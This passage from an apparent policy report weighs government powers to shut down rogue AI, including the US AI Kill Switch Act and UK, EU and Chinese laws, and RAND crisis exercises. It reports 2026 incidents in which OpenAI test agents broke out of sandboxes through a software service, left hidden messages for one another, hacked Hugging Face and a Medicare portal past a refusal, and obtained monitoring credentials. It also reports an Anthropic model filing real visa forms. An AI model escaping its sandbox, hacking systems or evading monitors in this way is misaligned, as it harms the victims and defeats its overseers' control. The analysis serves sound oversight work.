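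That seems fair, because the general shutdown was a side effect of a rule about foreigners. A company with better identity checks could have obeyed the order and kept serving Americans. A dangerous model used only by American staff inside the company could also have kept running.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the US House of Representatives, would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order them to use it. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917.

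The bill covers any AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. It applies to a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt.

Read literally, the revenue test might exclude a company's newest model, which is likely to be its most capable, until at least the following January, because that model earned nothing in the previous year. DHS could perhaps avoid this by treating a series of models as one technology. The bill also requires DHS to update the definitions of the companies and systems covered, first within 90 days and then every year.

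DHS could issue an order once it had determined that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It enters a "loss-of-control scenario," which means that it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

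The last of these is very broad. It includes disobeying an instruction in a high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without permission and gaining unauthorised access to the model's own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Most of these would fall far short of loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report* defines it.

The broad definition is useful, though, because DHS may act only after an incident has occurred. DHS could act when a model hid something from its monitors, whereas a narrower definition might force it to wait until people had died. The main safeguard against overreaction is that an order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. For example, DHS could start by having the company block certain accounts, and shut the whole system down only if that failed.

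A company that received an order would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where possible, and confirm to DHS that it had complied. DHS would then check, by inspecting the site if necessary. The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but the order would stay in force while it waited. If DHS did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

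Preserving the weights makes sense for investigators, but an order under the bill would therefore contain an AI without neutralising it. The company would also have to carry out the order itself. As Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains, DHS would have no direct access to developers' servers. This should work when the AI is running in the company's own data centres and its engineers can still control them. If copies were running on rented or stolen machines elsewhere, the company could no longer carry out the order.

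DHS could fine companies up to $2 million a day for violating the act, and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the higher rate, a company that only just met the $500 million revenue test would lose a year's qualifying revenue in 25 days. The largest developers earn far more. DHS would have to give notice and an opportunity for a hearing before imposing a fine, so in an emergency lasting hours the fine could work only as a threat. The attorney general could also ask a court to intervene.

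Reporting is the slowest part of the scheme. A company would have 15 days after becoming aware of an incident to tell DHS. That might be reasonable for a full investigation, but it is much too long for a first warning. In the invented case, the untraceable cloud accounts reappeared overnight. DHS should not have to rely on a victim or a newspaper to learn of an incident sooner. Requiring a short notice within hours, followed by a full report, would fix this with little extra effort.

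The bill had gained cosponsors from both parties by early October, according to PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation. On 26 November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). House Democrats had just elected Lieu to their fourth most senior post, and he wanted the bill to pass in December, before the outgoing Congress ended on 3 January 2027. If it did not pass by then, he would have to reintroduce it.

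### Would it have covered the Hugging Face breach?

Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Press reports linked the bill to the breach, but the bill's main provisions were probably settled before the disclosure, because the copy Lieu published is date-stamped 13 July, more than a week earlier.

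That may be why the bill is so poorly suited to the breach. It covers systems that companies offer to others, but the agent combined one of OpenAI's GPT models with a model the company had not yet released. The bill also covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing," where red-teaming means deliberately trying to provoke a system into failing. Roll Call quotes OpenAI describing the breach as part of an internal evaluation of its models' ability to attack computers.

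A government lawyer could still argue that the test was not red-teaming, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and a test that reaches another company's computers is no longer controlled. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that it was still "other structured testing," a phrase the bill does not define, and that nobody was buying access to the unreleased model. Both readings seem reasonable, which is a problem for a department that has to act the same day. But a request for reconsideration does not suspend an order, so DHS could issue the order first and argue about it later, if its officials were willing to take the risk.

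New rules from DHS could solve only part of the problem. The bill lets DHS update which companies and systems are covered, so it might be able to include unreleased models. But DHS cannot change the bill's definition of an incident, which contains the exclusion for testing. Congress would have to do that, perhaps by specifying that the exclusion no longer applies once a system affects computers outside the test.

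Some exclusion for tests makes sense because testers deliberately try to make models sabotage shutdown instructions and deceive their monitors, and a company that had to report to DHS every time they succeeded might test less. But developers usually test a new model before they release it, when they know least about what it can do. A law that stops applying during tests therefore does not cover some of the times when a model is most likely to escape.

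### Leaving the switch with companies

On 16 September 2026 Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, tried to fast-track a different bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require companies to include a kill switch in any advanced AI model they sell in the United States, but would let them decide when to use it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy asked for unanimous consent, which a single senator can refuse, and that Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, did so.

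Paul argued that such an open-ended mandate could affect search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI. Kennedy rejected the proposal because another study would cause more delay. Republican Tom Kean Jr introduced an AI Emergency Button Act in the House on 24 September.

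Paul's objection has some force against a bill with no clear limits, but much less against the AI Kill Switch Act, whose cost and revenue thresholds exclude nearly all medical software. Software built on a large company's model would still stop working if the model did. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that businesses have built AI so deeply into their work that a shutdown could disrupt them overnight.

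Leaving the decision to companies could be faster, because their engineers see the logs first and would not have to persuade an official who has never seen the system. But a company would lose revenue and anger customers as soon as it shut its system down, while its rivals' products kept running. Most of the harm from waiting could fall on other people. Under Kennedy's approach, a government that disagreed with the company's decision would have no new way to overrule it. It would make more sense to require companies to use the switch in defined circumstances and let DHS order its use when they don't.

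Neither approach would guarantee that the companies' customers could stop the agents in their own systems. ITPro cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79 per cent lacked a tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks, which sells security products and so has an interest in the result, had forecast 60 per cent. Another bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would address this problem more directly by having the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for controlling agents. Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) says the bill is meant to help organisations see and stop the agents in their networks.

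California already has a faster reporting rule than the one in the House bill. Under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, developers of the most advanced models normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The act does not let the state shut anything down.

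Congress could weaken state rules of this kind. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on advanced AI, would prevent states from imposing new obligations in areas including incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published a summary of a revised version that would let states keep laws that are more protective, but Broadband Breakfast reports that the revised text had not been published.

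### Britain's refusal

The British proposals would have avoided the problem of unreleased models, because they cover data centres and would apply whether or not anyone had sold an AI system or was testing it. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would allow regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers." The minister could order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system it uses or deploys, in an AI security or operational emergency, according to ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*. Mondaq reports that there would have to be reasonable grounds to believe that the technology was compromised and likely to cause large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or harm to human life.

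In September 2026 Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power in the House of Lords. He argued that the government had no clear statutory power to order an emergency shutdown. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* quotes him calling the power a "vital safety net" for stopping a runaway system before it could compromise infrastructure.

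The government rejected the idea on 11 September. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking access to models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. The spokesperson also said companies were responsible for making their products safe, and pointed to the government's AI Security Institute and the bill's other protections for data centres. Officials were still considering narrower measures.

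In *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, Hale (2026) quotes a blunter version of the point about development abroad: superintelligent systems created in the United States would steamroll Britain anyway.

This is a good argument against relying on a British switch, but a weak one against having it. Clement-Jones wanted a minister to be able to stop a system running in Britain, which the government could do whatever happened abroad. A country without a clear power of this kind might also delay a coordinated shutdown. The government did not say what it would do about a rogue AI in a British data centre whose owner refused to switch it off.

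UK law might give the government some means to respond. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, which includes disruption to communications, energy or health services. The regulations can prohibit activities and allow property to be confiscated. They lapse after 30 days, or within about a week if Parliament does not approve them. The Communications Act 2003 also lets ministers require the regulator to suspend a telecoms network to protect public safety or national security. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in 2025, would let ministers direct the organisations it regulates to deal with threats to national security.

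The disagreement is largely about the word "clear." A minister could probably find a legal way to order a shutdown, but her lawyers might have to write the regulations during the emergency. No government used the 2004 act's emergency powers in the act's first 20 years. A specific power would let officials draft the order, identify the buildings and practise the shutdown with their owners before an emergency.

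### The European Union and China

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had powers to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind chatbots. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require its provider to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

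The EU's AI Act treats the most capable models as posing "systemic risk," normally when their training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its preamble mentions loss of control and models that copy themselves, so the act is clearly meant to cover rogue AI. But the procedure comes from product regulation. The Commission would normally investigate first, and it may begin a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting any measures. There is no emergency timetable for general-purpose models.

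The reporting rules are better. Providers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 sets deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying out its own weights.

The AI Act has a gap like the one in the American bill. It generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. It does apply to testing in real-world conditions, but it would be hard to say whether that includes a laboratory test that accidentally reached the outside world. Mondaq adds that European authorities can order the withdrawal of some high-risk AI systems, but that it is unclear how this would work for an AI hosted outside the EU.

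China has much stronger powers over networks. Its Cybersecurity Law allows temporary restrictions on network communications in a region, with the approval of the State Council (China's cabinet), to protect national security or deal with a major public-security incident. Even before the law existed, the authorities cut most of Xinjiang off from the internet for about ten months after the riots of July 2009. Regulators can also suspend a generative AI service that breaks their rules, but those rules, issued in 2023, do not apply to systems that a company develops without offering them to the Chinese public. American, European and Chinese lawmakers have all written rules for AI as a product, which makes the rules awkward to use against a system that escapes before anyone sells it.

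In 2025 China's State Council revised its national emergency plan and listed AI security among the risks, alongside epidemics and cyberattacks. AI now falls under an existing system that requires officials to grade emergencies by severity and to handle prevention, warning, response and recovery. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) examines how to apply these four phases to advanced AI, and finds that concrete mechanisms for prevention and warning were still being developed. It proposes filling this gap with the safety policies that AI companies use in other countries, under which developers test a model for dangerous capabilities before release and decide in advance which safeguards each result requires.

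The proposal would work best for dangers that show up in tests. If a model hides its abilities or escapes during a test, the planned safeguards may never take effect, and the authorities would have to rely on the response phase. In that phase, if they knew which region to isolate, China's power to do so could be very useful.

### Are the plans good enough?

The United States has no comparable plan for AI, but it does have one for cyberattacks. Officials grade each incident from level 0 to level 5 on a scale that the Obama administration adopted in 2016. Level 5 is an imminent threat to wide-scale critical infrastructure, the stability of the national government or American lives. The FBI leads the investigation, DHS helps the victims, and the office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates intelligence. If a rogue AI attacked the power grid, officials would at least know which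 agency was responsible for each of these tasks.

The scale would be less useful before an attack, because it grades incidents by their consequences. An AI that was renting processors under false names might get a low grade or none. The plan coordinates agencies but gives them no new powers. Officials could agree that an incident was at the highest level and still have to work out whether section 706 let them disconnect anything.

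In a RAND study, Somani and colleagues recommend that developers and governments agree on warning signs and lines of communication before an incident. This is sensible and fairly cheap, and it would help even in a false alarm. To guide a minister who receives a warning she cannot verify, a plan would also have to link particular warning signs to particular legal powers. For example, if there were evidence that a model had copied its weights to an outside server, officials might be allowed to order one data centre disconnected for 24 hours, with a judge reviewing any extension. Because such a short order would do limited harm if the warning were wrong, officials could reasonably give it on weaker evidence than a national shutdown would need.

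The table sets out the main powers, including three that were not law in late November 2026.

| Who decides | Legal basis | What they could order | How fast | Which systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US president | Section 706 of the Communications Act | Closing communications facilities | After a proclamation; for wires, only in a war or threat of war | Networks, but probably not the processors in data centres |
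| US president | International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Blocking transactions | After declaring a national emergency | Accounts and services with a foreign interest |
| US Commerce Department | Export controls | Denying access to foreign nationals | When the company receives a letter | Models shared abroad or with foreign nationals |
| US Homeland Security Department | AI Kill Switch Act (in committee) | Slowing, restricting or shutting down a system | As soon as practicable after an order | Large commercial systems, outside testing |
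| AI companies | AI Emergency Button Act (blocked in the Senate) | Using their own kill switch | Whenever the company decides | Advanced models sold in the United States |
| UK ministers | Civil Contingencies Act | Measures set out in emergency regulations | At once, with Parliament's approval needed within about a week | Potentially any system in the UK |
| UK ministers | Last-resort power (rejected by the government) | Shutting down a data centre or the AI in it | No fixed time; regulations would have to come first | Systems in British data centres, released or not |
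| European Commission | AI Act | Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model | No emergency timetable | General-purpose models on the EU market |
| China's State Council | Cybersecurity Law | Restricting communications in a region | Once it approves | Networks in that region |
| Chinese regulators | Generative AI rules of 2023 | Suspending a service | After finding a violation | Services offered to the Chinese public |

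## How did governments respond when AI agents broke into real systems in 2026?

In the summer of 2026 AI agents broke into the computers of outside organisations, and no government used an emergency power to stop them. By the time officials learned that an AI developer's agents were responsible, the break-ins were over. The incidents are better evidence of how long governments take to find out and what they do afterwards than of whether they would order a shutdown. In June 2026 an American order led the developer Anthropic to switch off two models. This was closer to a shutdown decision, but officials issued the order because they feared what people might do with the models.

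### The Hugging Face breach

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking OpenAI's test of how well its models could attack computers, and they had weaker safeguards than the company's public models. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and had to exploit a flaw in some software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Agents that were stuck looked for answers elsewhere.

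The agents got out through Artifactory, a service that supplied software to the sandboxes and had limited internet access. They left messages for one another in it and made it send requests to the internet for them. OpenAI had several chances to notice. An internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call let the test continue. On 4 July the agents crashed Artifactory. Engineers rebuilt it, accidentally wiping the message board, and restarted the tests without understanding what the agents had been doing. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

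The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. The agents ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses AI to sort through security alerts, flagged the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and told law enforcement. At that point, the company still did not know whose model had attacked it.

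During its investigation, Hugging Face asked commercial AI models to analyse the attacker's log of more than 17,000 events. The models' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own machines. A government that switches off commercial AI services in an emergency could also be switching off the tools that victims need to understand the attack.

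OpenAI received another alert on 19 July, traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. It stopped the tests, quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed some of its training runs. In the meantime, the agents had gone back into OpenAI's network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. Axios reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from OpenAI's security monitoring tool. A system acting to avoid detection might have used credentials like these to interfere with the evidence.

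The breach does not meet the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of loss of control, because OpenAI could stop the agents once it knew about them. OpenAI also says they were cheating on a test, not trying to escape from people. Much of this depends on OpenAI's own account. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warnings of May and June, though a company has little reason to invent warnings that it missed.

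### The Medicare breach

The Australian case is better documented on the government's side, because in November a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from them.

An OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency. On 18 June US time (early on 19 June in Australia), it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's national health insurance scheme. It read parts of the portal's program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

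Nobody in Australia noticed the breach. OpenAI found it while reviewing old training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack, and had documented it by 12 August. At 2.42 am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email about 36 hours later, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

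| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke in | 11 July | 18 June |
| Victim found out | By 16 July, from its own monitoring | 11 September, from OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI identified its agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | By 21 July | 10 September |
| Delay from break-in to notification | At most 10 days | 12 weeks |
| First to act | Hugging Face, by closing the flaws and rebuilding machines | Services Australia, by taking the portal offline |

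By Australian dates, 88 days passed between the break-in and the switch-off. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done, which was a failure of monitoring. It then knew for at least 29 days before it told Australia, and the switch-off came five days later. A reporting law could shorten only the delay in telling Australia, because the deadline normally starts when the company becomes aware of an incident.

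Taking the portal offline was the first containment measure by a state in either case, and it shut down the victim's computer rather than the attacker's. This was sensible because others could still exploit the flaw, but it could not have affected the agent, which had finished its work in June.

Services Australia treated the breach as an ordinary software flaw and rated its impact "low." The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email. The agency had not planned to contact the institute until the following week. A member of the minister's staff suggested telling the institute soon, "as we will get asked when they were advised." The low rating was fair as a measure of damage, but an agent hacking its way past a refusal is important to know about even if it steals nothing valuable. An agency that ranks incidents by damage will tend to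 be slow to report this behavior.

The documents also show that governments have their own reasons to keep such incidents quiet. The agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything about the breach without the other's consent.

### Australia's response

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in late September and set up a task force to review it. On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He said the company had waited to understand the facts first, and had learned to notify people even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, and that the company had by then told more than 100 organisations worldwide about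 incidents involving its agents.

Kwon said that OpenAI now monitored models in real time during tests. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company had told the government of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. This is only one case, and OpenAI was under intense scrutiny at the time, but it suggests that most of the 12-week delay was avoidable without any new law.

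On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review. It promised a new AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for breaching mandatory safety rules, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report cyber incidents quickly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that officials will also consider making it an offence for developers not to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm.

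The agent broke no current law, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, and the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The new promises still need legislation, which the government planned to introduce by the end of 2026 and pass in early 2027.

### The American response

State officials were the first in the United States to demand answers from OpenAI. In late August Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena, and others asked it to preserve documents. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach in September. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Press reports said this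 investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the breach may not have prompted it.

President Trump preferred to leave most of the work to the companies. On 29 September several of them signed a voluntary White House accord, which he called morally binding. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities, hire outside auditors and set up an independent committee to oversee the teams doing the checks. Company representatives later met officials to plan the next steps. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the internal teams and auditors were due by the end of 2026 and the committee's first meeting by 31 January 2027.

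AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reports that Trump refused to slow AI development, arguing that a slowdown could give Chinese firms an advantage. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force named after his preferred term for AI and led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other leaders he named came from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. None came from the Department of Homeland Security, which helps victims of cyberattacks under the existing national plan.

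The task force had 120 days to review the risks and existing laws and recommend a response. Clayton had already rejected a pause. He thought consumer-protection and product-liability law could deal with harms from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Those laws mostly make a company pay after the harm has happened, so they would be little use against a system that nobody could stop.

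An incident tested the task force within days. On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the department's website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but found the real one when the practice form failed to load. The department processed none of the applications.

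The task force replied that AI companies must report such incidents immediately and repair any harm. According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), it called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but named no penalty for ignoring it. A week later, MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) still described mandatory reporting as something the task force was considering. In the same month, three federal agencies published voluntary advice on handling incidents during the training of advanced models. It is unclear what would have happened to a company that did not report an incident.

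In November the task force urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. This could help, because companies may not look as hard for incidents if they expect to be punished for what they report. Australia also plans some protection for companies that report promptly. But companies have a much stronger incentive to report if they are penalized for staying silent, and in the United States they weren't.

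The government also had few people of its own to check what companies told it. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported on 8 November that the federal centre that tests AI models had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The centre's budget of $10 million a year was about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

### After the midterm elections

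Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats planned to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents. House members from both parties also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, partly to respond quickly when an AI system malfunctions. Its members will use their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to work out the cause and advise Congress.

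Such a group could help Congress respond to the next incident, but it cannot give orders. Trump can also veto any bill. An override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. The Democrats had won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, so even if they all voted to override, they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin, a podcast host who favours stronger rules, thinks incident reporting and kill switches might win majorities of that size. He cites polling in which four in five Americans want AI safety rules even if they slow development, but admits that a strong standalone law would be much harder to pass. Through November, no American official had publicly ordered a developer to stop training or testing a model because its agents had broken into something.

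### The order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Five months earlier, on 12 June, the same government had imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two of the most advanced models in the world. The order barred even Anthropic's foreign employees from using them, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

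The government cited national security. According to a legal article on Mondaq, it was concerned that Mythos could help hackers find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The ban on Fable, at least, seems to have been temporary, because Anthropic released an updated version, Fable 5.1, on 1 September.

Customers suffered much of the harm. British users lost access without warning, and Anthropic's standard terms exclude liability for suspending a service that the law prohibits. A business that used one of the models for part of its work had to find a substitute or do the work by hand. The order also gave other governments a reason to avoid depending on American AI. That could matter in a real emergency, when Washington might need them to trust its explanation for a sudden shutdown.

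The order is good evidence that the United States will act against a leading AI company before anyone has been hurt. Officials did not wait for a new law or a public disaster, and they accepted some disruption abroad.

This case is much weaker evidence that governments would stop a rogue AI. The government feared attacks by people, so it only had to deny them access, and the company cooperated. The general shutdown was a side effect. With a rogue AI, the government would have to stop the system itself, which would probably cause Americans serious harm, and it might have to do so without the developer's help.

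The US government reacted more forcefully to a possible misuse in June than to an actual break-in by AI agents in July. One explanation is that officials could readily use export controls against foreign users but had no tool that clearly fitted an American company's accident. Another is that OpenAI had already stopped its agents, so officials had nothing urgent to order. Officials may also find it easier to imagine a foreign hacker than an AI that nobody directs. The first two reasons are enough to explain the difference, so the milder response in July does not show that American officials would tolerate a rogue AI that was still active.

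### Were these warning shots?

According to the warning-shot hypothesis, a visible but survivable incident would move states to strong action before a worse one occurs. The "Last-minute Wake-up" plan described by Barnett and colleagues depends on a similar assumption. OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot" for the world. For testing the hypothesis, a reasonable minimum for strong action is a binding rule or order that limits what developers may do and carries a penalty.

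Australia offers the best evidence that a breach led a government to regulate AI. In December 2025 its government abandoned a promise of mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, as Mondaq's *Australia Now Has A National AI Plan. Now What?* describes. Less than a year later, and about seven weeks after Albanese announced the Medicare breach, it promised mandatory rules, a regulator and possible criminal penalties. The breach very likely contributed to this change.

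The breach may have sped up a change that was already coming in Australia. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said it had confirmed the government's existing priorities, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. Politicians often say this after an embarrassment, so the remark is weak evidence. The larger problem is that the promised law was not yet in force, and nothing announced by November would have stopped OpenAI from running the same tests again.

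The American evidence is weaker. The accord and the task force followed the breaches, but they also followed public warnings from technology executives, and both allowed development to continue. The strongest American action of the year, the order against Anthropic, came before the public knew about any of the break-ins. Evidently a government could take strong action without a visible incident, and as of November the publicized break-ins had not led to strong action in the United States.

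The size of the response also had little relation to the size of the breach. The agents did far more to Hugging Face than to Medicare, where they read some files on an outdated statistics server. Yet the Medicare breach led to more ambitious promises. It affected a government institution that Australians value, and the company had taken weeks to notify the government. Much of the anger was about this delay, and prompt notification became a central demand in both countries. Notification is useful, but it would not by itself contain AI agents.

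Defenders of the hypothesis can reasonably reply that these incidents were too small to test it, since they killed nobody. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the incidents disclosed so far had caused neither widespread deaths nor more than $1 billion in damage. Under the draft bill it describes, a federal judge could halt a model only if it posed a near-term risk of causing damage above that sum, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. People who hope for a warning shot usually mean something closer to that scale, and deaths would probably produce a much stronger reaction than these incidents did.

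However, the June order was not prompted by deaths either, so a lack of deaths cannot fully explain a weak response. The reply also makes the hypothesis very hard to refute, because its defenders could say after any disappointing response that the incident was too small. To make it testable, they would need to say in advance roughly how much harm would be enough, and then accept the result.

A hostile AI would also have good reason to avoid giving any warning. OpenAI's agents were easy to notice in hindsight. They crashed a server, left messages where engineers could read them and attacked a company with good monitoring, yet OpenAI still took weeks to understand what they were doing. Governments may well get several more warnings from careless systems like these, but a system that was deliberately hiding might give none until it was too late for a warning to help.

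## What do officials choose in crisis exercises?

No official in 2026 had to decide whether to stop an AI that was still attacking, but players in tabletop exercises do face that decision. The most relevant exercises come from RAND, whose researchers ran a scenario called Robot Insurgency with four groups over two months starting in spring 2025. Smith and colleagues published the results that October. Their study is probably the closest thing to direct evidence of what American officials would choose, although most of the players were not officials.

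### The Robot Insurgency exercises

Each run lasted two hours and needed no preparation. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in a crisis. A facilitator played the national security adviser. Each player represented a department but didn't have to imitate its actual head. The committee heard options from its staff and had to recommend something to the president.

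In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems for water and power. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players discuss who might have done it, how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

The second turn takes place a week later. Investigators have confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are now spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking control of factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

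A real committee might not learn so clearly or so soon who was responsible. OpenAI took a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended to trace it to its own agents, even though it had the agents' logs. RAND settled the question between turns, which let it study how people respond to a known rogue AI but skipped the period of uncertainty in which a government might do the wrong thing or nothing.

### Who the players were

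RAND's participant table lists four kinds of players. "Principals" here means people who have held senior posts, such as deputy secretary of a department.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
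| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| All players | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. All 11 players in the fourth run had worked in government, but only 6 of the 39 in the other three runs had. So when Smith and colleagues report what players "in all exercises" wanted, three of the four groups they are describing were mostly analysts. They do not separate the officials' views from the analysts', so we cannot tell whether the two disagreed.

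The officials were also unusually likely to have thought about AI. RAND looked first for people whose offices dealt with AI policy, then added people from national security agencies and others who had shown an interest in AI. A real cabinet would probably include several people who had never thought about a rogue AI. They might take longer to believe that an AI had gone rogue, or might defer to whichever adviser sounded most certain.

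### Responses depended on attribution

The players' preferred response in the first turn depended heavily on who they blamed for the attack. If China had launched it, they considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they might want a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks before the AI spread.

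The players saw these responses as mutually exclusive. A government could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so guessing wrong could be worse than waiting.

Given this problem, the players looked for measures that they would take whoever was responsible. Smith and colleagues call these "no-regret" responses:

- strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military systems, such as those for command and communications
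- isolating data centres that might be compromised
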